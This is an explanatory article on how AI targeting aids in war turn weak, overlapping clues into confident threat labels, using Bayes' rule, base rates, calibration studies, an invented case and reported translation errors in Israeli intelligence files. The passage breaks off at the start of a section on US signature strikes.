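# How AI targeting aids turn weak evidence into confident threat labels

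## How clues are combined into a threat score, and why rare targets make it err

A targeting aid is software that collects, ranks or labels possible targets for the person who decides whether to strike. Military and legal writers usually call it a decision support system and distinguish it from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks a target without further human action. The practical difference, according to Blanchard and Bruun (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, is that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies someone can attack at once, while a targeting aid's mistake causes harm only if a human acts on it.

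Armed forces have used computerised aids for decades, in air defence for example. The newer ones learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. According to *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), an article on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, they are now fully integrated into armed conflicts, mostly in the planning and targeting work that comes before the use of force. Some search images for vehicles or buildings. Others assess people. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists uses that include predicting a person's suspected links with a terrorist organisation, or their seniority in it, from their contacts with others in the network. Software that assesses people has to combine scattered clues into one verdict, and simple arithmetic explains much of what can go wrong.

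### From data to label

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the process of identifying targets into stages. A state first decides which class of people counts as a lawful target, such as the active members of an armed group. Then someone chooses a method for sorting people and the features to sort them by. The classic feature is a uniform. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, and Wolf calls the uniform a proxy feature, meaning a sign linked closely enough to membership to stand in for it. Fighters who hide among civilians wear no uniform, so the software must rely on weaker signs, such as whom a person phones or how often they move house.

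The software turns these signs into a score for each person and labels everyone above a threshold as a suspected member and proposed target. A human operator reviews the case only after this labeling, and then approves or rejects it. If nobody knows where the person is, they must be located in a further step.

The system applies the label when a person's score passes the threshold, before the approver has seen anything. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 labels more people, even though the evidence about each of them hasn't changed. If the screen shows only the label, the approver can't tell a person just above the threshold from one far above it.

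### One clue and the base rate

Before any clue comes in, the best estimate of the chance that a person belongs to the sought group is the base rate, the share of the scored population that belongs to it. A clue changes that estimate according to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the clue is among members than among everyone else. Bayes' rule, which gives the updated estimate, is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false.

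> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. Converting the posterior odds to a probability gives the posterior probability, which accounts for both the base rate and the clue. If one person in a hundred is a member, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A clue four times as common among members as among non-members raises the odds to 4 to 99, a probability of 4/103, or 3.9%. The clue nearly quadruples the probability, but the person is still very probably not a member.

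The verdict of a whole system works like a single clue. Take a population of 1,000,000 with a base rate of 1%, so 10,000 members and 990,000 others. Let the system have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the members, and a false positive rate of 10%, meaning that it wrongly flags 10% of the non-members. It flags 9,000 members, misses 1,000, and flags 99,000 people who do not belong to the group. Of the 108,000 flagged people, 8.3% are members. That share is the system's precision:

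> precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Bayes' rule gives the same result in fewer steps. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 90/10 = 9, so it raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, which is a probability of 9/108, or 8.3%.

Nothing has malfunctioned here. The system sorts nine people out of ten correctly, and an official could truthfully call it 90% accurate. (A program that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate.) The mistake comes when somebody hears "90%" as the chance that a flagged person is a member. The 90% describes what happens to members; the approver has a flagged person on the screen, and for each flagged member there are eleven flagged people who are not. With sensitivity and false positive rate held fixed, everything depends on how rare the members are:

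| Base rate | Members flagged, per million people | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 50,000 | 90% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 99,990 | 0.09% |

The top row matters for testing because a developer who tries the system on a file with as many known members as non-members will correctly measure a precision of 90%. That figure will fall sharply once the system runs on a whole population. To make half of the flags right at a base rate of 1%, with sensitivity still at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. To make nine out of ten right, it would have to fall to 0.1%. Such rates are plausible (the US National Security Agency reported rates below 1% for SKYNET, its test of a classifier on Pakistani phone records), but rarer targets require even lower ones.

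### Several clues, and clues that are really one

A threat score seldom rests on one clue. Combining two clues exactly means multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio for the first clue, then by the ratio for the second clue *among people who already show the first*. That second ratio is hard to estimate because it requires data on combinations of clues, and ten yes-or-no clues have 1,024 combinations. The usual shortcut is to multiply the prior odds by each clue's separate ratio.

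Except by coincidence, the shortcut is right only if the clues are conditionally independent. This means that members who show the first clue are just as likely to show the second as members who don't, and the same is true among non-members. Two good clues will still tend to occur together in the population as a whole, because members often show both. This doesn't make the shortcut wrong, but it can give wrong results when clues occur together for some reason other than membership.

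Copying is the simplest such reason. Suppose an informant says that a man attends the group's meetings, and such a tip is four times as common for members as for anyone else. An analyst enters it in the man's file. A partner agency reads the file and puts him on a watchlist, and a third database imports the watchlist. The software treats these as three clues, each with a ratio of 4, and multiplies 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The odds go from 1 to 99 up to 64 to 99, a probability of 39%. The correct figure is still 3.9%, because once the tip is in the file, the watchlist entry follows whether or not the man is a member, so its own ratio is 1. Treating clues with a common origin as separate confirmations is called double counting. A fourth entry would raise the figure to 72%, past a threshold of "more likely than not".

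Most clues overlap in part rather than copy each other outright. For example, a phone call, a shared chat group and a visit to a certain house may all follow from having a particular cousin. The right figure then normally lies between 3.9% and 39%, and finding it requires data on combinations of clues.

Errors in the records cluster in much the same way. The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) warned that matching files can merge information about different people into one record, making many facts about a person wrong at once. Five false facts from one bad merge look like five clues that agree. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a critic of AI targeting systems, describes them as several algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. A later algorithm can easily treat as evidence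 what an earlier one only inferred.

### Good rankings with bad numbers

A naive Bayes classifier, a standard machine learning method, explicitly assumes that clues are conditionally independent given the class. It multiplies the base rate of each class by the separate probabilities of the clues within that class, then picks the class with the largest product. *Robustness quantification* (2025) calls the independence assumption "often unrealistic", a limitation well known to the method's users.

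Yet naive Bayes works better than its assumption of independent clues would suggest. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, compared it with three more elaborate learning programs on 28 public data sets. It was more accurate than one of them, the decision-tree program C4.5, on 19 of the data sets. Clues did overlap in these data sets, but the degree of overlap barely predicted how well naive Bayes would do against the other programs.

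They explain that a classifier which only has to name the likelier class needs an estimate on the correct side of one half. In their example, the true probability is 0.51 and the classifier estimates 0.99, but it still picks the correct class. They also work through a case of double counting, with two equally common classes and three clues, the second of which duplicates the first. Suppose the first clue alone would give a probability of membership *p*, and the third, which is independent, would give *q*. The correct rule picks "member" when *q* is greater than 1 − *p*. Naive Bayes counts the duplicated clue twice and picks "member" when *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). On a plot of *p* against *q*, the two rules disagree only in two narrow regions. With *p* at 80% and *q* at 35%, both pick "member", though the correct probability is 68% and naive Bayes gives 90%. With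 *p* at 60% and *q* still at 35%, the correct probability is 45% but naive Bayes gives 55%, so it wrongly picks "member".

That is a good defence of naive Bayes as a sorter, but it assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally serious. Domingos and Pazzani note that in medicine, for example, they are not. A commander who wants to strike only when the probability of a threat is above 90%, or who has to weigh the chance of killing a civilian against other considerations, needs the probabilities to be accurate.

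Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, measured the cost of inaccurate probabilities in a more harmless setting, a charity deciding which past donors to write to. About 5% would give, and a letter cost $0.68, so a letter was worth sending whenever the chance of a gift times its likely size exceeded that. Naive Bayes ranked the donors very well, but its scores were too close to 0 and 1 because clues tend to be positively correlated and the classifier repeatedly counts what they have in common. On the 96,367 people in the test set, its squared error was 0.101, worse than the 0.096 from assigning everyone the base rate. A charity that trusted the scores would have made $9,531, less than the $10,560 from writing to everyone.

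Zadrozny and Elkan then sorted the training examples by score and divided the list into ten equal bins. They replaced each new person's raw score with the share of actual donors in the bin where that score fell. This kept the ranking, except within bins, and the profit rose to $14,642.

Ranking ability and calibration are separate properties. Ranking ability is the tendency of members to score higher than non-members. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen member outscores a randomly chosen non-member, and an AUROC of 0.5 means no ranking ability. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) defines calibration as agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, so about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability should be true. Squaring the odds in every score leaves the ranking unchanged but ruins the calibration. A score from 1 to 100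 is therefore not necessarily a probability, even though it looks like a percentage. Wolf interprets a reported 1-to-100 rating of suspected militants as the probability that each one is a militant. That may be right, but checking it would require counting how many of the people rated 90 really were militants.

The same split appears in systems that have little to do with naive Bayes. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a language model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved nine problems, about 10%. Its AUROC was 0.71, so it tended to give higher estimates to the problems it solved. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 23,391 answers from language models, with an average stated confidence of 79%, an accuracy of 52% and an AUROC of 0.72.

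Classifiers differ in how overconfident they are. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work in which some recent neural networks are among the best calibrated, and other work in which certain classifiers are inherently overconfident, even with plenty of data and few parameters. Rarity seems to make overconfidence worse. In the experiments of *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025), predicted probabilities were more inflated when the positive class was scarcer. Corrections like the charity's bins are now routine. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026), which applies naive Bayes to patient data, includes one because clues that are not independent can make the raw output overconfident. But such a correction requires cases with known outcomes,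 and it has to be adjusted when the base rate changes.

### What many weak clues can do

Weak clues can justify strong confidence if they are independent. Suppose a person shows ten signs, each twice as common among members as among others, and no two signs share a source. Together they multiply the odds of membership by 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024, which raises the probability from a base rate of 1% to 91%. Wolf makes the same point with ten proxy features that barely matter individually, although a person who shows all ten has a 90% chance of being a member.

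Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, imagine an investigation that draws on three sources. An informant in Europe places a man in Afghanistan in June 2001, business records in Texas show that he took scuba training, and a computer captured in Pakistan contains an al-Qaeda plan to have divers mine cruise ships. None of these sources could have copied from the others, and together they are a sound reason to investigate him.

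The result is touchy, though. If each of the ten signs is really 1.6 times as common among members, and not twice, all ten together give 53%. Few people will show all ten in any case. Suppose that 60% of members and 30% of others show each sign, in the same population of a million with 10,000 members. A threshold on the number of signs then does this:

| Signs required | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
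|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 60 | 6 | 91% |
| 9 or more | 464 | 142 | 77% |
| 8 or more | 1,673 | 1,574 | 52% |
| 7 or more | 3,823 | 10,486 | 27% |

At the strictest setting, the labels are reliable, but the system misses more than 99% of the group. A force that wants more targets will lower the threshold. Lowering it from eight signs to seven flags 2,150 more members and 8,912 more non-members. Wolf calls this the commander's dilemma, since fewer false flags mean more missed targets, all else equal. The table shows the favourable case, in which the signs are perfectly independent and the ratios are known exactly.

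### The dispute over data mining for terrorists

Much of this came up twenty years ago in a debate about counterterrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, parts of the US government took an interest in data mining, the search of large databases for patterns that predict future events. According to Stanford CIS (2006), a centre for internet law, the government argued that statistical analysis of emails, phone calls and shopping habits could find the few terrorists in a large population.

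Jonas, a data scientist at IBM, and Harper, of the Cato Institute think tank, responded by pointing to the base rate. They gave the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time and a disease that one person in a thousand has. Terrorists are far rarer than people with this disease. Even so, in a population of 300 million, the test would correctly identify 297,000 sick people but also send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy, so only 9% of its positive results would be correct.

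They also argued that terrorist attacks are too few and too different from one another for a model to learn a pattern from them. Companies that look for card fraud, by contrast, train their models on thousands of known frauds a year. They wanted investigators to work outward from known suspects instead. The CIA already knew of two of the 9/11 hijackers, and several of the group shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card. In terms of Bayes' rule, the base rate is much higher among a known suspect's contacts than in the general population.

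Their most telling example is a list made soon after the attacks by Hank Asher, owner of the data company Seisint. He searched for people in America with characteristics that he thought might suggest terrorist ties, including ethnicity and religion, and got 1,200 names, five of them hijackers. Jonas and Harper call that a false positive rate of more than 99%, meaning the share of listed people who were innocent. The term usually means the share of innocent people who are flagged, which here was minute, some 1,200 out of nearly 300 million. The list was extraordinary as a ranking, since hijackers were about 65,000 times more common on it than in the country at large, but as a set of labels it was wrong about 1,195 of the 1,200 people. Jonas and Harper also rightly object that Asher made the list after the attacks, when he knew what the attackers had been like.

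The National Research Council's committee reached a similar conclusion two years later, though it accepted that counterterrorism would need information technology to handle large amounts of data. It found that even well-managed programs were likely to return significant rates of false positives, especially if they were highly automated. Data mining had been useful against consumer fraud, but the committee expected it to help less against terrorism because so little was known about which patterns indicate terrorism. It concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

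The Noisy Channel (2008), a blog that quoted this verdict, replied that every data-mining technique yields false positives and that what matters is whether it does better than the alternatives. The point is fair, although the blogger had not yet read the 352 pages. Human analysts also flag innocent people, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software must do so more often. Chatham House (2019), a London policy institute, later wrote that prediction might spare most people intrusion if it can accurately direct attention to the few who pose a threat.

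These replies are strong when the output is a list of leads. With a precision of 8.3%, an analyst finds a member in one in twelve files instead of one in a hundred, and the other eleven people lose some privacy. The replies are much weaker when the output is a list of people to attack, because those eleven may be killed unless a later check catches the error.

Despite the warnings, the US government has made big moves, especially since 2018, to spread machine learning across its national security agencies, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. In war, an army fighting an organisation with tens of thousands of members has known members to train a model on, which Jonas and Harper said people searching for terrorists lacked. The base rate is also far above nineteen in 300 million. But even at the 1% base rate in the first example, the same arithmetic gives eleven wrong flags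 for each right one.

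## A worked example: phone contacts, social media posts and location in one risk score

Armed forces rarely publish the evidence behind an individual threat score, so this example is invented. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story from July 2026, follows a man called Christo from a phone alert to a recommendation to attack. Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian deaths in war, made it with the AI Now Institute. Both openly criticise these systems, and AI Now describes the project as showing militaries "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies". Christo's case is therefore not evidence of how often real systems err, but it gives each clue in his file and the threshold, which is enough to do the arithmetic.

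### Christo's file

Two neighbouring countries are at war. One army is watching a town in the other's territory, where its software has detected unmarked trucks at a disused community centre. The software logs every phone that enters the site, dozens a day. One of these phones sends a text message, which the software intercepts and translates. The analyst on duty can't read the regional dialect, and the human translator is unavailable. The translation contains the words "launching soon", which set off an emergency procedure. Telecoms records link the phone's SIM card to Christo, aged 30.

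The army already scores the town's residents from 1 to 10 for their likelihood of belonging to the enemy army, and it classes everyone with a 7 or more as a member. Christo has exactly 7. These are the reasons on file:

- About 20% of his Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections belong to the enemy army.
- He phoned members of that army six times in two weeks.
- Software classed two of his Telegram posts as sympathetic to his country's military, and two Facebook posts as possibly endorsing its actions. Several known soldiers liked the Facebook posts.
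- Cameras picked him up near a major base three times in recent weeks.

The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the label. He skips some of the evidence and confirms the label. Airwars doesn't say what probability a score of 7 stands for, and the analyst has no way of knowing.

### Contacts and calls

The first two clues come from link analysis, which infers a person's affiliation from contacts, calls and shared groups. A program builds a network in which each person is a point and each contact is a line between two points, then marks the known members. For everyone else, it calculates features such as the share of their contacts who are known members, how often they call those members, and how many steps separate them from the nearest one. A classifier trained on known members and presumed civilians turns these features into a score. Airwars mentions random forests, a method that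 combines the outputs of many decision trees.

Link analysis works because members of an organisation know one another. If 1% of the town were soldiers, about 1% of a random sample of its residents would be soldiers, but the figure for Christo's Facebook connections is about 30%.

But people's contacts are their relatives, neighbours, old classmates and colleagues, not a random sample, and soldiers have all of these too. Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 1,000 soldiers, and each soldier is close to ten civilians whom no other soldier knows. A rule that flags everyone close to a soldier will flag 10,000 civilians, ten for every soldier, even if it finds all the soldiers. Counting the share of contacts, as in Christo's file, flags fewer people. The civilians still flagged are the ones with the most soldiers in their lives, such as a soldier's brother who has met the whole unit.

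A score can also include family ties as an explicit input. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that Israel's Lavender system ranks suspected militants using intercepted phone calls and a person's family tree, for example whether the father is a known militant who served time. Having such a father may well make membership more likely, but any of his sons who never joined would have the same family history in their data.

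The file leaves out important details about Christo's contacts. Thirty percent of his Facebook connections could be six people out of 20 or 180 out of 600. Instagram followers choose whom they follow, so a man who runs a popular bakery near the base would gain soldiers as followers without seeking them out. The six calls could have gone to six soldiers or to one. If they all went to a brother who is also on the friend list, they add little to that list. The call records in Israeli profiles contain times, names and numbers, according to the Associated Press, and listening to the audio or reading a translated transcript takes an extra step.

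### Posts

A sentiment classifier gives a text a label such as positive, negative or neutral. Usually, a language model converts the words into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts those numbers into a score for each label. Training on posts that people have labelled adjusts both parts so that the scores match the labels. A newer approach is to ask a large language model for the label.

Sentiment is the wrong measure for Christo's file, though. A furious post about a bombed hospital is negative, but it doesn't endorse any army. Stance detection is closer to what the analyst needs because it classifies the writer as for a named subject, against it, or neither. The Associated Press reported that in 2021 the Israeli military described using AI for sentiment analysis, which measures the emotional tone of communications and can miss slang and jargon.

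How often these classifiers err depends heavily on the posts. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition on Arabic tweets. The winning system correctly labelled 86% of tweets about women driving, and another system correctly labelled 92% of tweets about electric cars and a school reform. Those are good results on topics that the systems had not seen in training.

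Posts with no clear stance were much harder to classify. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision and sensitivity in a score from 0 to 1. On women driving, the winner averaged 0.90 over the tweets for and against, but 0.66 once the tweets with no stance counted as a third class. That implies an F1 of about 0.20 on the third class, though this figure is rough because the class contained only 34 tweets. These tweets came from searches for a controversial topic, whereas an army that scans everything a town posts will mostly be reading posts with no stance. Albalawi and colleagues suggest that sarcasm and conditional support made the topic difficult, but they couldn't confirm it.

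Posts about an actual conflict seem easier to classify, perhaps partly because of how the test posts were chosen. *StanceNakba Shared Task* (Aldous, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports a best macro-F1 (the F1 averaged equally over all classes) of 0.96 on English posts about Israel and the Palestinians. The organisers found the partisan posts by searching for phrases such as "I stand with Israel", and labelled each post according to the search phrase. They removed the phrase before the test, but the views of people who write such slogans tend to be fairly easy to identify. The three classes were also the same size, which they wouldn't be in a town's everyday posts. On Arabic posts, about normalisation with Israel and refugees in Jordan, the best result was 0.87.

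Newer general-purpose models do well without special training. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with a reference set of labels, using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.66 and 0.78 on sentiment and stance. These scores are somewhat inflated because the same three models had voted on the disputed labels in the reference set. The two human coders' agreement with each other on stance was only 0.52 or 0.56, depending on the country. A line in a file that calls a post an endorsement is therefore an opinion, since two careful readers often differ about what a post supports.

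Irony can reverse the meaning of a clue, so a man who mocks the army with fake praise may be labelled a supporter. Almutairi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *BARRAC*, trained GPT-4o on 100 labelled Arabic tweets per task and got a macro-F1 of 72% for sentiment and 65% to 67% for sarcasm. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones are probably better. Sarcasm detectors also do worse on some varieties of English than on others. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports that classifiers lose accuracy, especially on sarcasm, when they are moved from varieties such as British English to ones such as Indian English. *Nek Minit* (2025) found weaker results on Australian and Indian English than on American. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes the shift from one kind of text to another as a long-standing obstacle in the field.

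Dialect causes similar trouble. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) found that almost all the models it tested answered exam questions less accurately when the questions were worded in a less prestigious Egyptian dialect. The choice of model can matter even more. In *Beyond Understanding* (2025), a small Llama model got 45.5% of the Palestinian items right in a test of Arabic figurative language, while a larger model from the same family got 95.5%. Claims that AI can or can't handle dialect are therefore too broad unless they name the model and the dialect.

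### What translation adds

Christo's analyst reads the posts and the text message only in translation. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026), the best recent test, covered 16 models and 16 varieties of Arabic. Most of the models translated dialect into high-quality English, and the serious failures came when they had to write dialect themselves. For translation into English, these results don't support Airwars's statement that large language models are "unable to account for nuances in dialect or context". However, the test sentences may have been in the models' training data, which Jon and colleagues call a major shortcoming.

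*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) also supports translation. It found that the moral content of posts survived when a recent Claude model translated them from English into Polish. But *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) showed that translation can shift the overall sentiment of a text, and that machine translation also narrows its vocabulary, particularly in words that express knowledge or doubt. Losing a "maybe" would matter in an intercepted message. In *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), one small Arabic model answered 68% of questions correctly in English but only 52% in dialect. Machine-translating the dialect questions into English first lowered the dialect score by about four points.

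A translation model can do well on average and still mistranslate the word a case depends on. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) found that small models mostly preserve emotion in translation, but one of them translated the Polish noun *sad*, which means "orchard", as the English adjective "sad". The phrase "launching soon" can be misread in a similar way, because people launch shops and songs as well as rockets.

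Errors of this kind weaken a clue. If three quarters of soldiers and one in eight civilians post endorsements of the army, the true likelihood ratio is 6. A classifier that catches 90% of the people who post endorsements and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't will flag 70% of soldiers and 20% of civilians. The ratio drops to 3.5, and nearly half of the flagged civilians never posted an endorsement.

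The figure of one civilian in eight may be far too low, because the enemy army in the story is the army of Christo's own country, which is at war. If half of all civilians post in support of it, the true ratio can't be higher than 2, however good the classifier is.

### Where he went

Location data can place a phone or a face near a certain spot at a certain time. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* describes one of several ways to locate a phone. A device called GILGAMESH, which simulates a cell tower from a drone, forces the phone to connect and then works out its position from its signals. Christo's file includes both kinds of location data: his phone at the community centre and his face, or perhaps his walk, on hacked street cameras.

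Inferring membership from this requires several more assumptions. Christo has to be the one carrying the phone, but his sister may be using a SIM card registered in his name. The camera match has to be right, and Airwars warns that tracking systems may pick out people who merely look like a target or follow a similar route. The reason for the trip also matters, because thousands of people have innocent reasons to pass a base on the main road into town, while few have one to visit a base at the end of a closed track.

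The useful comparison is with people who live on Christo's street and work where he does. If most of them also pass the base three times in a few weeks, the sightings have a ratio close to 1. The three sightings also aren't independent evidence if the same commute or visits to the same relative explain all of them.

### Putting the clues together

The rates in this table are invented for illustration. A real system would have to estimate them from people whose status was known independently. The last column starts from a base rate of 1% and adds one clue at a time with Bayes' rule, treating the clues as independent.

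| Clue | Members who show it | Others who show it | Likelihood ratio | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers among contacts | 80% | 16% | 5 | 4.8% |
| Calls to soldiers | 60% | 15% | 4 | 17% |
| Posts classed as support | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 41% |
| Sightings near the base | 60% | 20% | 3 | 68% |

The four ratios multiply to 210. Christo would fall far short of a threat label on any single clue, but together the clues make him more likely than not to be a soldier. Even so, about one in three people with the same file would be a civilian.

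The multiplication assumes that the four clues are independent among civilians. If they are, the share of civilians who show all four is 0.16 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.20, or about one in a thousand, compared with about 20% of members. In a population of a million with 10,000 members, 2,016 members and about 950 civilians would have a file like Christo's.

Christo might instead have a brother in the army. His friend list would then include his brother's friends, and he might phone his brother every few days, share posts about his brother's unit and drive him back to the base after leave. If one civilian in twenty has a relative like this, and half of those civilians show all four clues, then 2.5% of civilians have the complete set instead of 0.1%. The share of members who have it is still 20%, so the joint ratio is 8 and the probability that Christo is a soldier is 7.5%. The same 2,016 members now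 share their profile with 24,750 civilians.

Every ratio in the table is still correct in this second case, so an auditor who tested the clues one at a time would find nothing wrong. The error comes only from multiplying the ratios, which double counts evidence as in the previous section, even though no records were copied.

The base rate matters just as much:

| Base rate | Clues independent (ratio 210) | Mostly one cause (ratio 8) |
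|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 68% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 96% | 47% |

It isn't clear which row applies to Christo. He came to the analyst's attention at a suspicious site, where soldiers may be more common than in the town at large. But the site is considered suspicious because a program detected some trucks. The text message would outweigh the other four clues combined if it really announced an attack, but whether it did depends on the translation.

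The fictional system might not multiply ratios. Airwars says that risk scoring relies on decision trees, which split people by one clue and then look at the next clue within each group. A tree can therefore learn that calls add little once the contacts are known, but only if its training data includes many soldiers' brothers correctly labelled as civilians. The analyst's screen lists four reasons as if they were separate, with nothing to show that they overlap.

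### Errors in Israeli intelligence files

Real files can also go wrong in simpler ways. In February 2025, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker reported for the Associated Press on the commercial AI Israel used in its wars in Gaza and Lebanon (*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*). They interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, including three reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most spoke anonymously. The reporters also reviewed internal company data and documents.

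An intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. In one case, the software mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The person who checked the translation missed the error at first, but the officer happened to be there and caught it. Otherwise, people who had talked about payments could have ended up on target lists.

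In his other example, the system had treated the people listed in a spreadsheet as potential militants. The spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic, was attached to several people's profiles. It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 high school students from one area of Gaza. The officer said that the list was the only incriminating evidence in those profiles, and that the students could have been wrongly flagged if he hadn't noticed the mistake.

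Both stories come from one anonymous officer, who stopped the error himself each time. They show that such mistakes reach human reviewers and that a reviewer can miss them, but not how often this happens. Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now later told the first story with more certainty. In the Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she said that the model mistook "payment" for "payload" and added people to a targeting list, though she agreed that somebody had caught the mistake. The original report describes only a risk that people would be added.

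Gizmodo relays a Washington Post report that an internal Israeli audit found inaccuracies in some models used to translate Arabic communications. The Associated Press also notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, can make up text that nobody said. But the AP could not establish which OpenAI models the Israeli military was using.

The Israeli military replied that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated conversation used to identify a target. It also said its AI tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy". Microsoft first declined to comment. About three months later it acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war, Fortune reported, but said it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza.

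### Counting a common cause once

The direct remedy for overlap is to record where each clue came from. Each entry in a file would list the original observation (a call record, a camera image, a post), its date, and every database and program it passed through. Software can then group the clues that come from the same observation and count each group once. This would flag the informant's tip, described in the previous section, that became two watchlist entries. It would also show a reviewer that the only evidence against several suspects in Gaza was the same spreadsheet.

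Records of how each clue was processed are useful too. Christo's text message and posts all went through automatic translation. If the same model translated them and regularly mistranslates a word in his dialect, several clues will be wrong for the same reason, as happens when two people's records are merged by mistake.

None of this would find the brother, because the friend list, the calls and the camera images come from three separate sources whose origin records have nothing in common. Somebody has to ask whom Christo was phoning. If all six calls went to one number, and it belongs to a soldier at that base who shares Christo's surname, then the contacts, calls and sightings belong in one group. A simple rule is to keep only the strongest ratio in each group. That leaves 5 for the group and 3.5 for the posts, which multiply to 17.5 and give a probability of 15%. This is much closer than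 68%, but still twice the correct figure, because the brother also explains some of the posts.

Engineers met the same problem in sensor fusion, the combining of measurements from several instruments. Two radar stations that exchange data about an aircraft may each have used the other's estimate already, and often nobody can reconstruct how far. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method for this situation called covariance intersection. Each estimate comes with a covariance, which describes how large its errors tend to be and in which directions. If A and B are the covariances of two independent estimates, the covariance C of the best combination follows from

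> C⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + B⁻¹

The inverse of a covariance measures how much information the estimate contains, so this formula adds up the information. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead:

> C⁻¹ = w A⁻¹ + (1 − w) B⁻¹

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the engineer usually picks the value that makes C smallest. Suppose two stations each measure an aircraft's distance with a typical error of 10 metres. The first formula gives a typical error of 7.1 metres, which is right if the stations are independent and too low if one copied the other. Covariance intersection gives 10 metres whatever the weight. It guarantees that the combined estimate won't understate its error, however much the two inputs overlap, provided neither input understates its own.

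Covariance intersection loses less precision when the two sources are accurate in different directions. If one station is accurate to 1 metre in distance and 10 metres sideways, and the other has the reverse accuracy, the method reduces the error to 1.4 metres in both directions, compared with 1.0 metre for the formula that assumes independence.

A similar rule for threat scores raises each likelihood ratio to a power before multiplying, with powers that add up to one. With equal powers, Christo's four clues give a combined ratio of 3.8 (the fourth root of 210) and a probability of 3.7%. Putting all the weight on his contacts gives a ratio of 5 and a probability of 4.8%. Copies of a clue add nothing, and the file can never count for more than its strongest item. However, the guarantee from radar only partly applies here. Four clues that typically occur together in soldiers' brothers could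 be weaker evidence of membership than any one of them alone, and then even this rule would give too high a probability.

The conservative rule misses targets that multiplying the clues would catch. In the same population of a million, with a threshold of 50%, multiplying flags the 2,016 members who show all four clues, along with 950 civilians if the clues are independent. The conservative rule flags none of these people. If relatives explain the clues, multiplying flags the same 2,016 members and 24,750 civilians, and the conservative rule does not flag those civilians.

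An army that doesn't know which case it is in can look for evidence that the brother wouldn't explain, such as a captured unit roster. With a joint ratio of 8 and a base rate of 1%, raising the probability that Christo is a member to 50% would take new, independent evidence at least 12 times as common among members as among others. Raising it to 90% would take evidence 111 times as common.

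## US signature strikes and the Kabul strike of August 2021

In a signature strike, the attacker doesn't know who the people are and attacks them because their behaviour fits a profile. American officials contrast this with a personality strike, which targets a named person. The United States has used drones for both, mainly in Pakistan and Yemen.

### What counted as a signature

The US government has never published its list of signatures. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, collected what officials had told reporters, often anonymously. The signatures they described included large groups of armed men, militants in trucks heading for the war in Afghanistan, and men in training exercises. One senior official repeated a joke that the CIA mistook any three men doing jumping jacks for a terrorist camp. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, said, "The definition is a male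 between the ages of 20 and 40."

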